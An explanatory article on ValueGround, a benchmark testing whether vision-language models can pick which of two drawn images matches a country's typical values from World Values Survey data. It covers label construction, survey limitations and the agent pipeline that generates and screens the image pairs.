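# Testing Whether Vision-Language Models Can Match Pictures to a Country's Typical Values

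## What does a paired-image value test ask a model to do?

A paired-image value test evaluates AI systems that handle both pictures and text. The system gets the name of a country, a question about values and two pictures that represent opposite answers. It has to pick the picture that better fits what people in that country typically think, and the right answer comes from survey data. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in the most detail. It has 224 questions, each with its own pair of pictures, and tests six models on 13 countries, including Brazil, Great Britain, Japan and Turkey.

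The test evaluates vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call them multimodal large language models. A user can give one a photograph of a menu and ask for a translation, or a chart and ask what it shows. The model converts the image into numerical codes, processes these together with the words of the question, and writes its reply piece by piece. Its information about public opinion in Turkey or Japan comes mostly from the text and images it was trained on, which do not fairly represent either country's population.

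ValueGround takes its right answers from the World Values Survey, which tries to sample people fairly. The survey began in 1981 and uses one standardised questionnaire to interview representative national samples about religion, work, family, gender roles, democracy and attitudes to foreigners, among other topics. ValueGround uses the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and includes 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a record kept by the German social-science archive GESIS. India, one of the 13 countries in ValueGround, is a late addition, with data from 2023 according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Most respondents spoke to an interviewer face to face. National teams aimed for the statistical equivalent of at least 1,200 randomly chosen adults in any country of more than two million people, and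 1,500 in very large ones, according to the World Values Survey's description of the dataset.

The test is based on a survey whose interviewers tell every respondent that there are no right or wrong answers and that the aim is to learn the respondent's own opinion. A woman in Izmir, for example, tells the interviewer what she thinks. The model instead has to say what people in Turkey think, and its answers can be scored because it can be wrong about that.

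Researchers had used the survey to test language models before, but almost always in text alone, with a country, a question and a list of written answers. Wang and colleagues object that people, especially children, also learn values from illustrated storybooks and from watching how others behave. A vision-language model might choose the right answer when the options are sentences but the wrong one when the same options are scenes, and a text-only test would not reveal this. The nearest earlier work, Yadav and colleagues' *Beyond Words* (2025), paired images with World Values Survey questions, but the image represented the culture and the model chose among written answers. ValueGround instead names the country in words and presents the answers as pictures.

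### One question from start to finish

Question 63 in the World Values Survey's master questionnaire for the seventh wave is about trust in people of another nationality. Respondents say whether they trust such people completely, somewhat, not very much or not at all, and the interviewer records the answer as a number from 1 to 4. For the test, Wang and colleagues keep only the first and last answers, written as the sentences "I completely trust people of another nationality" and "I do not trust people of another nationality at all".

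Each endpoint then gets a picture. Both are comic-style drawings of one scene, with the same people in the same place, seen from the same angle. The difference lies in how the people deal with each other and in their body language. Two images of this kind, meant to differ only in which endpoint they show, form a contrast pair. The designers try to keep out readable text, flags, tick marks and anything else that would give the answer away. (How they produce such a pair, and how often they succeed, is a subject of its own.)

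The model receives a country's name, such as Great Britain, along with the question and the two drawings, labeled Image A and Image B. It is told in the prompt that the drawings show opposite endpoints, but it does not see the two sentences. It has to work out which drawing shows trust, judge whether people in Britain generally trust people of another nationality, and reply with one letter and a brief reason.

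Psychologists call this a forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick one of the options and cannot answer "neither" or "I don't know". The format makes scoring easy and gives a clear baseline, since random guessing would be right half the time. However, it doesn't record how confident the model is, so a model that leans slightly towards Image A gives the same answer as one that is certain of it.

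A program reads the letter and ignores the reason. The order of the images varies at random from question to question, so the program looks up which drawing was in which position to convert the letter back into an endpoint. It then compares that endpoint with the country label, which is the endpoint nearer to the country's average answer to that question and counts as correct.

For Britain, the drawing that shows trust is clearly the right choice. King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023), an analysis of the same wave, reports that 84% of the British public trust people of another nationality completely or somewhat. Even if all of them had said only "somewhat" and everybody else "not at all", the average would be 2.32, on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

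Suppose the prompt names Turkey instead of Britain and nothing else changes. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the Turkish data, lists 71 people who trust completely, 679 who trust somewhat, 1,052 who do not trust very much and 519 who do not trust at all. The unweighted average is about 2.87, which is nearer to 4 than to 1, so the correct drawing is now the one that shows distrust. A model that picks the trusting drawing both times gets Britain right and Turkey wrong.

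The Turkish figures also show that the "correct" picture need not match what most people in a country answered. Of the Turkish respondents who gave an answer, 22% said they did not trust foreigners at all, and three quarters chose one of the two middle answers, which neither drawing depicts. The correct picture for Turkey is only the nearer of the two extremes.

In symbols, let c be the country and q the question. The endpoints of q are o_A and o_B, and the images made for them are I_A and I_B. The model M returns a predicted endpoint, written ŷ:

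ŷ(c, q) = M(c, q, (I_A, I_B)), where ŷ(c, q) is either o_A or o_B.

The country label y(c, q) is also one of the two endpoints, and the model scores a point when ŷ(c, q) = y(c, q). Accuracy is the share of country and question combinations that score a point, counting only those with a usable label and a readable reply. The 224 questions and 13 countries give 2,912 combinations, and Wang and colleagues could compare answers in words with answers in pictures on 2,865 of them.

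The images depend on q and not on c, so every country gets the same pair. If Japan and Kenya had separate pairs, a model might match clothes or houses to the country's name without using the value. Because the pair is shared, any difference between a model's answers for Britain and Turkey must come from how it uses the country's name.

### What the model sees in each setting

Wang and colleagues run the test in three versions. In the picture task, the main test, the model sees the country, the question and the contrast pair, but not the written endpoints. The text-only control uses the same countries, questions and labels but replaces the images with the two written endpoints. The matching check leaves out the country. The model sees the question, the two written endpoints and the two images, and says whether the images are in the same order as the written endpoints or the reverse.

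| Setting | Country | Question | Endpoints in words | Images | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture task | yes | yes | no | yes | the image that better fits the country |
| Text-only control | yes | yes | yes | no | the written endpoint that better fits the country |
| Matching check | no | yes | yes | yes | "aligned" or "swapped" |

The picture task takes the input (c, q, (I_A, I_B)), the text-only control takes (c, q, (o_A, o_B)), and the matching check takes (q, (o_A, o_B), (I_A, I_B)). The right answer in the matching check depends on which image the designers made for which endpoint, not on the survey.

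The two extra versions, a text-only control and a matching check, help explain a model's mistakes. Suppose a model incorrectly picks the trusting picture for Turkey. It may wrongly expect most Turks to trust foreigners, in which case it should make the same mistake in the text-only control. Or it may have mistaken the distrustful drawing for the trusting one, in which case it should also fail the matching check. If it gets both of those right and still fails the picture task, the problem is in combining the country's values with the content of the pictures.

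The matching check is the weaker of these diagnostics because it makes the pictures easier to interpret. The model is given both sentences and only has to match each one to a drawing. In the picture task, it has only the question to help it interpret the drawings, and a tense conversation between two people could mean several things. A model can therefore pass the matching check and still misread the same pair without the sentences.

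Comparing the picture task with the text-only control also reveals what Wang and colleagues call a reversal, where the model picks one endpoint in words and the opposite one in pictures for the same country and question. In their example, Google's Gemma model was tested on Brazil with the survey item that a woman who earns more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. In words, Gemma chose "disagree", with the explanation that Brazilians, especially young ones, increasingly accept women's financial independence. In pictures, it chose the drawing of a couple in visible discomfort, with the explanation that traditional gender roles are still influential in Brazil. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, which is a good argument for scoring only the choice.

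### Whose values the answer is about

"Testing a model's cultural values" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

A paired-image value test can ask what a model "believes" about a country's people, meaning the prediction it gives when asked. Survey results can show that this prediction is wrong.

Another question is what the model itself favours. *VIVA*, by Hu, Ren and colleagues, comes closer to this. It shows a model one of 1,062 images of real-life situations and has it select the most appropriate action and name the values behind the choice. The standard is what human annotators judged to be right, not the opinion of any country.

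Another kind of knowledge concerns a country's food, dress, landmarks and the like, which Nyandwi, Song and colleagues address in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*. They collected images of culturally significant entities from 42 countries, generated 22 million question-and-answer pairs about them, and trained a model on those pairs.

A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. In Japan, only 16% of respondents trust people of another nationality, the lowest share among the 24 countries that King's College London compared. A model might recommend trusting foreigners when a user asks for its advice, but in the picture task it should still choose the distrustful drawing for Japan. That choice wouldn't mean the model is hostile to foreigners. Another model might recognise every temple and noodle dish in Japan and still get the trust question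 wrong, because recognising them doesn't require knowing how much people in Japan trust foreigners.

In ValueGround, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a prediction about people. They cast it as an "impartial evaluator" and have it choose the image that better matches the "typical value orientation" in a named country. They do not ask which answer the model prefers or which is morally better. They also tell it to use only visible signs of the value in question and to ignore ethnicity, clothing, language, architecture, geography and scenery. This is meant to keep knowledge of dress and landmarks from influencing the choice. The prompt in *Beyond Words* begins with "You are someone from" and the country's name. This instructs the model to play a respondent, which it could treat as a different task from judging a population as an outsider.

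Even when a question is clearly worded, a model can choose the right picture without knowing the country's values. A model that knows nothing about British opinion but favours friendly, tolerant answers will choose the trusting picture for both Britain, where it is correct, and Japan, where it is wrong. A single correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model knows anything about the country, and questions on which countries have opposite labels are much more informative than questions on which they all have the same one.

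The model also has to predict something narrower than "a country's values." Wang and colleagues warn that their labels are coarse averages that leave out the diversity of views within a population, and that nobody should read them as statements of what a country "believes" or use them to rank cultures. The labels also reflect a particular date, which the prompt does not include. According to King's College London, the share of people in Germany who trust other nationalities rose from 37% in 2006 to 60% in 2018. A model trained mainly on older writing about Germans could describe them accurately as they were in 2006 and still be marked wrong.

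## How does a survey become one right answer per country?

A country's answers to a survey question are a set of percentages, but the picture task needs one end of the answer scale to be correct. Wang and colleagues therefore select the questions, reduce each scale to its two ends, average the country's answers, and treat the end nearer the average as correct. Other reasonable choices would sometimes make the opposite picture correct.

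### Which questions stay in

Wang and colleagues keep questions about values, attitudes, perceptions, evaluations and feelings. They leave out questions about who the respondent is, such as age, country of birth, home language, occupation, ethnic group and party choice, and questions about facts and behaviour, such as tests of knowledge and membership of organisations. Of 290 candidate questions, 224 remain after this filter and a human check of the drawings.

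This is a broad definition of a value. A question about how safe people feel in their neighbourhood would count as a perception, yet a model could predict the answer from crime figures without knowing what people there care about. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes another benchmark built on the World Values Survey. It uses a narrower selection because some of the survey's questions captured experience more than values and others hardly varied between countries. That benchmark gives priority to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two axes (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values), and to questions that correlate strongly with those axes. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that the two axes explain 71% of the variation between societies. ValueGround's broader selection covers more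 of the survey, but a good score on it may partly reflect knowledge of living conditions.

### From percentages to an endpoint

Suppose a question has n ordered answers, coded from 1 to n. Wang and colleagues use the first and last as endpoints, because they consider any steps in between too fine to draw reliably. The middle answers still count towards the label, since the average includes them.

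Let p_k be the share of a country's valid answers that have code k. The average answer of country c to question q is then

μ(c, q) = 1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + … + n·p_n.

This is a weighted mean, in which each code counts in proportion to the share of people who chose it. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, −1 means "don't know", −2 a refusal, −3 a question that does not apply and −5 other missing answers. These codes are not positions on the scale, so only positive codes count as valid and go into the average.

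The middle of the scale is (n + 1)/2, which is 2.5 on a four-point scale and 5.5 on a ten-point one. The country label is

y(c, q) = o_A if μ(c, q) < (n + 1)/2, and o_B if μ(c, q) > (n + 1)/2.

A country has no right answer to a question if its average falls exactly midway between the two endpoints, or if its national team left the question out. Wang and colleagues can therefore score only 2,865 of the 2,912 combinations. Exact ties should be rare among averages of a thousand or more answers, so gaps in the data probably account for most of the other 47.

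The midpoint margin measures how far the average lies from the middle:

m(c, q) = | (μ(c, q) − 1)/(n − 1) − 0.5 |.

The fraction rescales every question to a range from 0 to 1, so four-point and ten-point questions are comparable. The margin is 0 when the average is at the midpoint and 0.5 when everybody chose the same endpoint. Turkey's average of 2.87 on trust in people of another nationality gives a margin of 0.12.

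The survey's question on confidence in labour unions shows how the rule works on real answers. These are the wave 7 results for China and Japan, in per cent:

| | A great deal | Quite a lot | Not very much | None at all | Don't know or no answer | Mean | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.5 | 58.1 | 27.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.25 | a great deal | 0.08 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 2.55 | none at all | 0.02 |

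China and Japan get opposite labels. The direction of China's label seems fair, since two thirds of respondents there have at least quite a lot of confidence in unions. Japanese respondents split almost evenly, 38.4% to 38.5%, and almost a quarter give no opinion. Yet the "correct" picture for Japan would show people with no confidence in unions at all, a view that about one in twenty respondents there holds.

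The Japanese label is also statistically fragile. The mean is only about 0.05 away from 2.5, and its margin of error is roughly 0.04, assuming the thousand or so usable answers are a simple random sample. If a program mistakenly included the missing answers, coded as −1 and −2, the mean would fall to about 1.7 and the label would reverse.

Even a solid label leaves out how much countries differ. When interviewers asked which groups people would not want as neighbours, 36% of respondents in Turkey mentioned people who speak a different language, compared with 4% in Australia. Both countries get the label "not mentioned", so a model could treat them as identical and still be correct for both.

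### Mean, majority or median

Take an invented country where people respond to a statement on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 4 (disagree strongly). The shares are 5%, 50%, 5% and 40%. The mean is

0.05·1 + 0.50·2 + 0.05·3 + 0.40·4 = 2.80,

which is closer to 4 than to 1. The label is "disagree strongly", although 55% of the people agreed.

One alternative is to label the country by majority, the side of the scale that more than half of the respondents chose. Another is to use the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from 1 to 4. The median here is 2, so both alternatives make "agree strongly" the correct endpoint.

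The table compares this country with three other invented ones. Its last column gives the spread of the answers, which is their variance divided by the largest variance possible on the scale.

| Shares for answers 1 to 4 (%) | Mean | Margin | Label by mean | Label by majority | Label by median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 50, 5, 40 | 2.80 | 0.10 | disagree strongly | agree strongly | agree strongly | 0.47 |
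| 0, 100, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.17 | agree strongly | agree strongly | agree strongly | 0 |
| 55, 0, 5, 40 | 2.30 | 0.07 | agree strongly | agree strongly | agree strongly | 0.94 |
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 2.50 | 0 | none | none | none | 1 |

If everyone in a country answers 2, the label is an endpoint that nobody chose. All three methods have this defect because it comes from reducing the scale to its ends, not from averaging. The margin in this case is only 0.17, even though everyone agrees. A small margin can therefore mean that a country is divided or that its people share a moderate view.

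The mean has the advantage of reflecting how strongly people feel. In the country with the 55% majority, eight times as many people disagree strongly as agree strongly, so strong disagreement might well be the better of two extreme pictures. But the mean treats the step from "agree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "agree strongly" to "agree", even though only the first involves changing sides. Counting from the middle of the scale, this gives a strong opinion three times the weight of a mild one. The survey data don't establish which weight is right, but the label would switch to "agree strongly" only if a strong opinion had less than about 1.3 times the weight of a mild one.

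When a question has only two answers, the mean, the majority and the median all favour the more common one. On a scale with an odd number of steps, the median can fall on the neutral middle step, which leaves the country without a label. This happens, for example, if 40% of people are on the agreeing side, 25% are in the middle and 35% are on the disagreeing side.

The methods also conflict in real data. One survey question uses a scale from 1 (government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone) to 10 (people should take more responsibility for themselves). In Colombia, which is not among ValueGround's 13 countries, 55.7% of respondents chose a number from 1 to 5, so the majority is on the government side. But the mean is 5.57, slightly on the personal responsibility side of the 5.5 midpoint. Part of the conflict comes from the answer 5, which 20.7% chose, compared with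 4.9% for 6. Many who chose 5 probably thought it was the middle of the scale. If everyone who chose 5 is counted as neutral, personal responsibility becomes the larger side, with 44% against 35% for government.

No label for Colombia is very reliable here. A benchmark could leave out cases with a margin below some threshold, or report accuracy separately for small and large margins. Wang and colleagues find that closeness to the midpoint is only weakly associated with reversals, but that finding is about whether the models are consistent, not whether the labels are right.

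### Scoring against all the answers

Researchers can also compare a model with the full set of survey answers instead of a single label. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, do this with written World Values Survey questions in ten countries. They use the probability that a model assigns to each answer to calculate a predicted mean and spread. They measure error as the distance between the predicted and real country means, divided by the length of the scale.

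Scoring against a binary label can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that for the invented country with a mean of 2.80, one model predicts 2.4 and another predicts 4.0. The first has an error of 0.4/3, or 0.13, and the second an error of 1.2/3, or 0.40. Under the binary label, the first model scores nothing because 2.4 falls on the wrong side of 2.5, while the second scores a point despite its larger error.

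Abels and colleagues found that models also produced much less varied answers than real populations did, even when the prompt named the country. A binary label cannot detect this, since a model that predicts the same answer for all Turks can earn the same point as one that predicts the right mixture. Abels and colleagues also discard questions for which 20% or more of a country's answers are missing, a rule that would exclude the Japanese answers on labour unions.

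This is harder with two pictures. A researcher could record how much probability the model puts on each image, but the right probability is unclear. For the same invented country, the mean lies 60% of the way along the scale, while 45% of people are on the disagreeing side. Either number could be the target, but one is above 50% and the other is below it.

### How old the answers are

The 13 countries did not answer at the same time or in the same way. The GESIS record of the fieldwork gives these details:

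| Country | Fieldwork | How people answered | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April–May 2017 | web, telephone | English |
| Germany | October 2017–March 2018 | in person | German |
| Russia | November–December 2017 | in person | Russian |
| Nigeria | December 2017–January 2018 | in person | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba |
| Mexico | January–May 2018 | in person | Spanish |
| Turkey | March–May 2018 | in person | Turkish |
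| Australia | April–August 2018 | post | English |
| Brazil | May–June 2018 | in person | Portuguese |
| China | July–October 2018 | in person | Chinese |
| Japan | September 2019 | post | Japanese |
| Kenya | May–June 2021 | in person | Swahili |
| Great Britain | March–September 2022 | in person, web, post | English |
| India | June–July 2023 | in person | Hindi |

As of December 2026, the American answers are more than nine years old and the Indian ones a little over three. The Russian answers predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ten of the 13 countries finished their surveys before the pandemic. A model that accurately reflects current opinion could therefore lose points, most easily on questions where the survey margin was small.

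Newer data are coming slowly. The seventh wave closed with a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study. The eighth had started that January and was due to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Alexander (2022) gives a completion date of the end of 2028 in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a project record that now includes a final report on South Africa's interviews of late 2024. The two survey organisations are running the European part together under an agreement (European Values Study, 2023). Several countries had already started fieldwork and many others were due to start in 2026 and 2027, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026.

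Funding is one likely reason for the uneven timing. The World Values Survey expects each country's lead investigators to raise money for their own fieldwork, and in return lets them analyse the new data before the public release. Once the data are public, ValueGround's designers could replace the labels and keep the drawings for any question that stays the same. Labels that changed between waves would then help test whether a model's idea of a country is out of date.

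### Translation and response styles

*About this Resource*, a guide to cross-national survey data, recommends checking that the question means the same thing in every country, that the answer categories are equivalent, and that each survey sampled the same kind of population. It warns that a shared language may not make even the United States and Britain comparable. For a label, the answer categories matter most. If a translation of "quite a lot" is a little weaker than the English phrase, more people will choose it, and the country's mean will move towards confidence even though opinions are the same.

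Interview languages also limit who can answer. Teams in India used only Hindi, which fewer than half of Indians speak as their mother tongue, and teams in Kenya used only Swahili. The answers labeled "India" therefore come only from people who could be interviewed in Hindi. People may also answer sensitive questions differently on paper than to an interviewer in person, which would affect comparisons between countries such as Japan and Turkey. The master questionnaire tells interviewers not to read out "don't know", but a postal survey like Japan's has no interviewer to follow that instruction. This may help explain why so many Japanese respondents gave no opinion on unions.

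Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the topic. Some people prefer the ends of any scale, and others avoid them. In the table of invented countries, the shares of 5, 50, 5 and 40 would become 55, 0, 5 and 40 if everyone who agreed mildly had the habit of answering "strongly". Nobody changes sides, but the mean falls from 2.80 to 2.30, which reverses the label based on it. The majority label stays the same, which is a point in its favour.

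It offers less protection against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. Suppose the mean would be 2.6 without this habit, and a tenth of respondents, otherwise like the rest, say "agree strongly" to everything. The mean drops to 0.9·2.6 + 0.1·1 = 2.44, and the label changes from disagreement to agreement. The habit also adds votes for "agree", so it could change a narrow majority.

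### Are the answers comparable across countries?

Survey researchers have argued for years about whether scores can be compared across countries, mostly under the name of measurement invariance. The argument concerns indices, which combine several questions into one score. An index of emancipative values, for example, includes questions on tolerance of homosexuality and whether children should learn independence. Meitinger (2023) distinguishes three levels of comparability. Configural invariance means the questions form the same construct in every country. Metric invariance means each question is linked equally strongly to the construct in every country. Scalar invariance also makes the construct's averages comparable, because people with the same underlying value give the same answers on average wherever they live.

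Alemán and Woods tested the survey's value indices in 2016. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), they warned that the indices lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies, so comparisons beyond that group are not meaningful. If people's tolerance of homosexuality helps predict their view of children's independence in Germany but not in Uganda, a single score from both questions does not measure the same thing in the two countries.

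Welzel and Inglehart, in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), replied that this is the wrong test. They argue that patterns among country averages exist in their own right, and that an index should be judged by how it relates to things outside the survey. Answers about emancipative values can correlate poorly among individuals even when the country averages correlate strongly with important features of societies. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a response published on the sociologist Maksim Rudnev's website, Welzel adds that two countries may reach the same total through different mixtures of answers. If equal totals go with equal outcomes, he argues, those mixtures can be treated as interchangeable. He also argues that averaging over many people removes the random error in individual answers.

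Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, finds this unconvincing. A score of 0.5 could mean tolerance, a belief in independence, or a moderate amount of both, and he sees no reason why one should make up for the lack of the other. A strong correlation doesn't prove much either, since a researcher who looks for a variable that correlates with national income will find one. He also objects that under Welzel and Inglehart's approach the researcher simply decides that a concept exists. Welzel replied that, by this logic, medicine could no longer define health.

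The dispute has continued. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, attribute much of the apparent incomparability to arithmetic, because answers have little room to vary together where nearly everybody chooses the end of a scale. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, call key parts of that argument conceptually and statistically incorrect. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of index scores. The practical effect can be moderate. When *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed trust in scientists across 68 countries and regions with different scoring methods, some rankings changed and others did not.

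ValueGround avoids part of this problem because each label comes from one question, not an index, so it does not have to assume that tolerance and independence belong together. But these tests need other questions for comparison, so they cannot show whether people in Kenya and Germany understood a single question the same way. Welzel and Inglehart's defence does not solve this, because their argument about mixtures applies only to totals, and averaging removes random error but not the effect of a slanted translation or a national habit of agreeing. The label's main protection is that it depends only on which side of the midpoint the mean falls. An error that moves a mean by 0.2 on a four-point scale can reverse only labels with a margin below 0.07.

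The European Social Survey might provide firmer labels. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses it and cites earlier studies that found better comparability for the survey's short questionnaire on personal values. However, the latest round in that analysis covers only 29 European countries and Israel, so a picture test built on it would leave out Brazil, China, India, Japan, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, where a model's knowledge of local values is most in doubt.

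## How are two images made that differ only in the value?

The two endpoints of a question each need a picture. If two illustrators separately drew complete trust in foreigners and no trust at all, they would probably invent different people in different places. A model might then pick one drawing for its sunnier street or happier crowd rather than for the value it shows. Wang and colleagues try to rule this out with three criteria for every contrast pair.

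Semantic alignment means that each image shows its own endpoint through visible details, such as what people are doing, how they treat one another or which objects are present. Minimal contrast means that the images share the same scene, people, framing and drawing style, and differ mainly in the details that separate the endpoints. Shortcut suppression means that neither image reveals the answer through readable text, labels, flags, check marks, crosses or parts of a screen interface.

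The criteria conflict. A sign telling foreigners to leave would clearly show distrust, but it would be a shortcut. A border fence in one picture and a street party in the other would also be clear, but the scenes would no longer match. A change small enough to keep the scenes matched may be too small to express the endpoint. Wang and colleagues accept that an image can only partly capture an abstract value, and aim for pairs in which a viewer can still recognize the intended difference.

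### Earlier contrast pairs

The paired design comes from research on whether models are sensitive to how words combine. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts assemble 400 test items, each with two photographs and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that only detects which words occur cannot tell the captions apart, so matching each caption to its photograph requires using the word order.

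The model scores all four combinations of caption and photograph. Under the strictest measure, the group score, it solves an item only if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. Only one of the six ways to choose two combinations out of four is right, so a model scoring at random would solve 16.7% of items. People solved 85.5%, and the best model 14.5%. The group score is still the most widely used measure for matched sets of images and captions, according to *Test-Time Matching* (2025). ValueGround does not use it because a model makes only one choice per pair in the picture task.

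Some Winoground items take both photographs from a single series, so the two usually show the same people with a similar background and lighting. These items are the closest to ValueGround's pairs. Most models solved none of them, while people solved 91.3%. Thrush and colleagues suspect that the models' image processing was too weak to tell such similar pictures apart, and so the models chose the same image whatever the caption was. A closely matched pair therefore tests a model's vision as well as its understanding, and ValueGround needs the matching check to help separate the two.

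Expert-made pairs can also test the wrong thing. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 items and found that only 171 directly test whether a model understands how words combine. Some of the others depend on a tiny or blurred detail, some have a caption that fits both photographs, and some require outside knowledge, such as which of two animals is cold-blooded. CLIP, a widely used model for comparing images with text, got a group score of zero on the 38 items with hard-to-see details.

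The test is still hard without the flawed items. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, solves 11.7% of the 171 clean items. This is only slightly better than its 10.75% on the full set, and still below chance. *BEiTScore* (2026), however, reports two models of this general type that consistently beat chance on Winoground.

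Winoground had to rely on photographs that already existed. With an image generator, researchers can turn one picture into another, which allows much closer matches but introduces errors. *VisMin* (2024) edited photographs by machine and kept only results that at least four of five annotators approved. Only 26% of the images passed one check, mainly because changes to the number or position of objects often looked unnatural. In a separate check, 80% showed the requested edit and no other changes.

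Image generators have improved since then, but they still make unintended changes. In a human check of 800 edited pairs, *RePair* (2026) found that 93.3% of edits stayed within the intended change. The figure was 89.8% for image edits alone, even though the pairs had already been filtered. Several datasets from 2026 therefore combine machine editing with automatic checks and human review. *MinCU* (2026) uses Google's Nano Banana 2 for the editing, and *DreamRealm* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT Image 2. ValueGround uses both generators.

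### From a question to two drawings

Wang and colleagues divide the work among an image generator and three agents: a planner, an editor and a critic. Each agent is a vision-language model with instructions for one job, and it passes on its results in a fixed format. They run the whole process once with GPT-5.4-mini as all three agents and GPT Image 2 as the image generator, and again with Gemini 3 Flash as the agents and Nano Banana 2 as the generator. Each question therefore has two contrast pairs, and every result that involves images is an average over both.

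The planner starts from the question and its full list of answers, selects the endpoints, and writes each one as a sentence that makes sense alone. This is necessary because some survey labels can't be drawn as recorded. For example, the recorded answers to the question about unwanted neighbours are just "mentioned" and "not mentioned".

It then describes one scene that can support both endpoints, and divides the scene into locked attributes, which must stay the same, and editable attributes, which may change. For a question on whether children should learn responsibility at home, the finished pictures differ in whether a child does household chores, such as feeding the dog. The child, the dog and the room would be locked, and the child's activity would be editable. The plan also lists risks, such as places where readable text might appear.

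The plan's format allows several drawing styles, but Wang and colleagues used only the comic style because it made the generators' output more stable. The scores therefore apply to drawings, and a model might interpret photographs of the same scenes better or worse.

During development, the planner kept producing three kinds of bad plan, which its instructions now rule out. For questions about what people ought to do, it planned images that differed only in whether an object was present. A question about whether having children is a duty to society might become one picture with a baby and one without, which shows who has children but not who feels obliged to. The planner also turned habits and long-term attitudes into a single momentary action, and it set questions about what is important in everyday life in specialist surroundings that most people never enter.

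The planner must also avoid split-screen layouts and scenes that make sense only by comparison, since each image should be interpretable alone. Another check rejects plans whose rewritten endpoints just repeat the survey labels or lose key words from the question. The reasons for a rejection go into the next prompt, so each new plan must meet more explicit constraints than the last.

Once a plan passes, a program builds the image generator's prompt directly from it, without using a language model again. The generator draws a neutral base image that fixes the people, layout and framing but does not answer the survey question. For the question about how much control people have over their lives, the base image shows a person in a boat. In one finished picture, the boat is tilted and stranded and the wheel does nothing. In the other, the person steers forward through the waves.

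The editor writes two instructions, one for each endpoint, and each should make the smallest change to the base image that expresses its endpoint. The editor may not use emotion to show the difference unless the question is about emotion or attitude. Without this rule, cheerful faces could mark the more agreeable answer across many questions, and the choices of a model that tends to pick cheerful pictures would look like judgments about each country. The system also adds a fixed text to every instruction to suppress writing, interface elements and dramatic expressions.

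The critic then examines the base image and both edited images, together with the question, the plan and the instructions. It records any problems with each image under the three criteria and chooses one of four actions:

| Decision | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Both images fit, the difference is small and there are no shortcuts | The pair goes on to screening |
| Redraw | The instruction seems right but the drawing went wrong by chance | The generator redraws the failed image |
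| Revise the edits | The instruction is vague, targets the wrong detail or changes too much | The editor writes a new instruction |
| Replan | The scene or the intended contrast is wrong | The process restarts with the planner |

(The main text of the paper describes a redraw as a request for a new base image. The table follows the more detailed appendix.)

If only one image failed, the other stays unchanged so that a good drawing does not get worse in the next round. If the critic accepts a pair despite having recorded a problem, a simple program overrides the decision. A problem with the meaning leads to a new plan, and any other problem leads to revised edits.

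For each question, the system tries up to three plans and attempts the edits up to three times under each, producing at most nine candidate pairs. If none succeeds, it saves the latest images with notes on what went wrong so that people can inspect them.

### A question that took three attempts

One survey question is about whether it is important to know about science in daily life. This question could easily lead to the specialist scenes that the planner has to avoid. For example, a chemist at a laboratory bench is an easy way to picture science but has little to do with most people's daily lives.

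The first pair failed on semantic alignment because it did not express the two endpoints clearly enough. The fault lay in the scene, so the planner made a new one. The second pair showed the contrast better but failed on shortcut suppression because the drawings contained readable text. The scene could stay, so only the edits were revised. The third pair followed the same plan, had no readable text, and met all three criteria.

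The question had used one of its two replans and one of the edit retries under the new plan. It made sense to fix the scene before the text, because cleaning up the text in a scene that expressed the wrong thing would have achieved little.

### Which pairs are good enough?

Wang and colleagues score finished pairs on four items. Two of them cover semantic alignment, one for each image.

| Item | Scale | Highest score | Lowest score |
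|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: fit of image A | 0–2 | clearly and completely expresses endpoint A | does not favour A, or fits B better |
| Q2: fit of image B | 0–2 | clearly and completely expresses endpoint B | does not favour B, or fits A better |
| Q3: pair similarity | 0–2 | images differ mainly in the intended contrast | scene, people or composition differ substantially |
| Q4: no shortcut | 0–1 | no obvious giveaway | text, flag, check mark or similar cue |

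A fit score of 1 means that an image is closer to its own endpoint than to the other but gives only partial or generic evidence for that endpoint. In an example from the instructions for human annotators, the question is whether children should learn unselfishness at home, and one picture scores 1 because it does not show the parents. The pair scores 0 for similarity because the two images differ throughout, and 0 on the last item because they contain visible text.

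A pair enters the test only if

Q1 + Q2 ≥ 3, Q3 = 2 and Q4 = 1.

The rule is strict about similarity and shortcuts but more lenient about how well each image expresses its endpoint. At least one image must express its endpoint fully (a fit score of 2), but the other may do so only partly (a score of 1).

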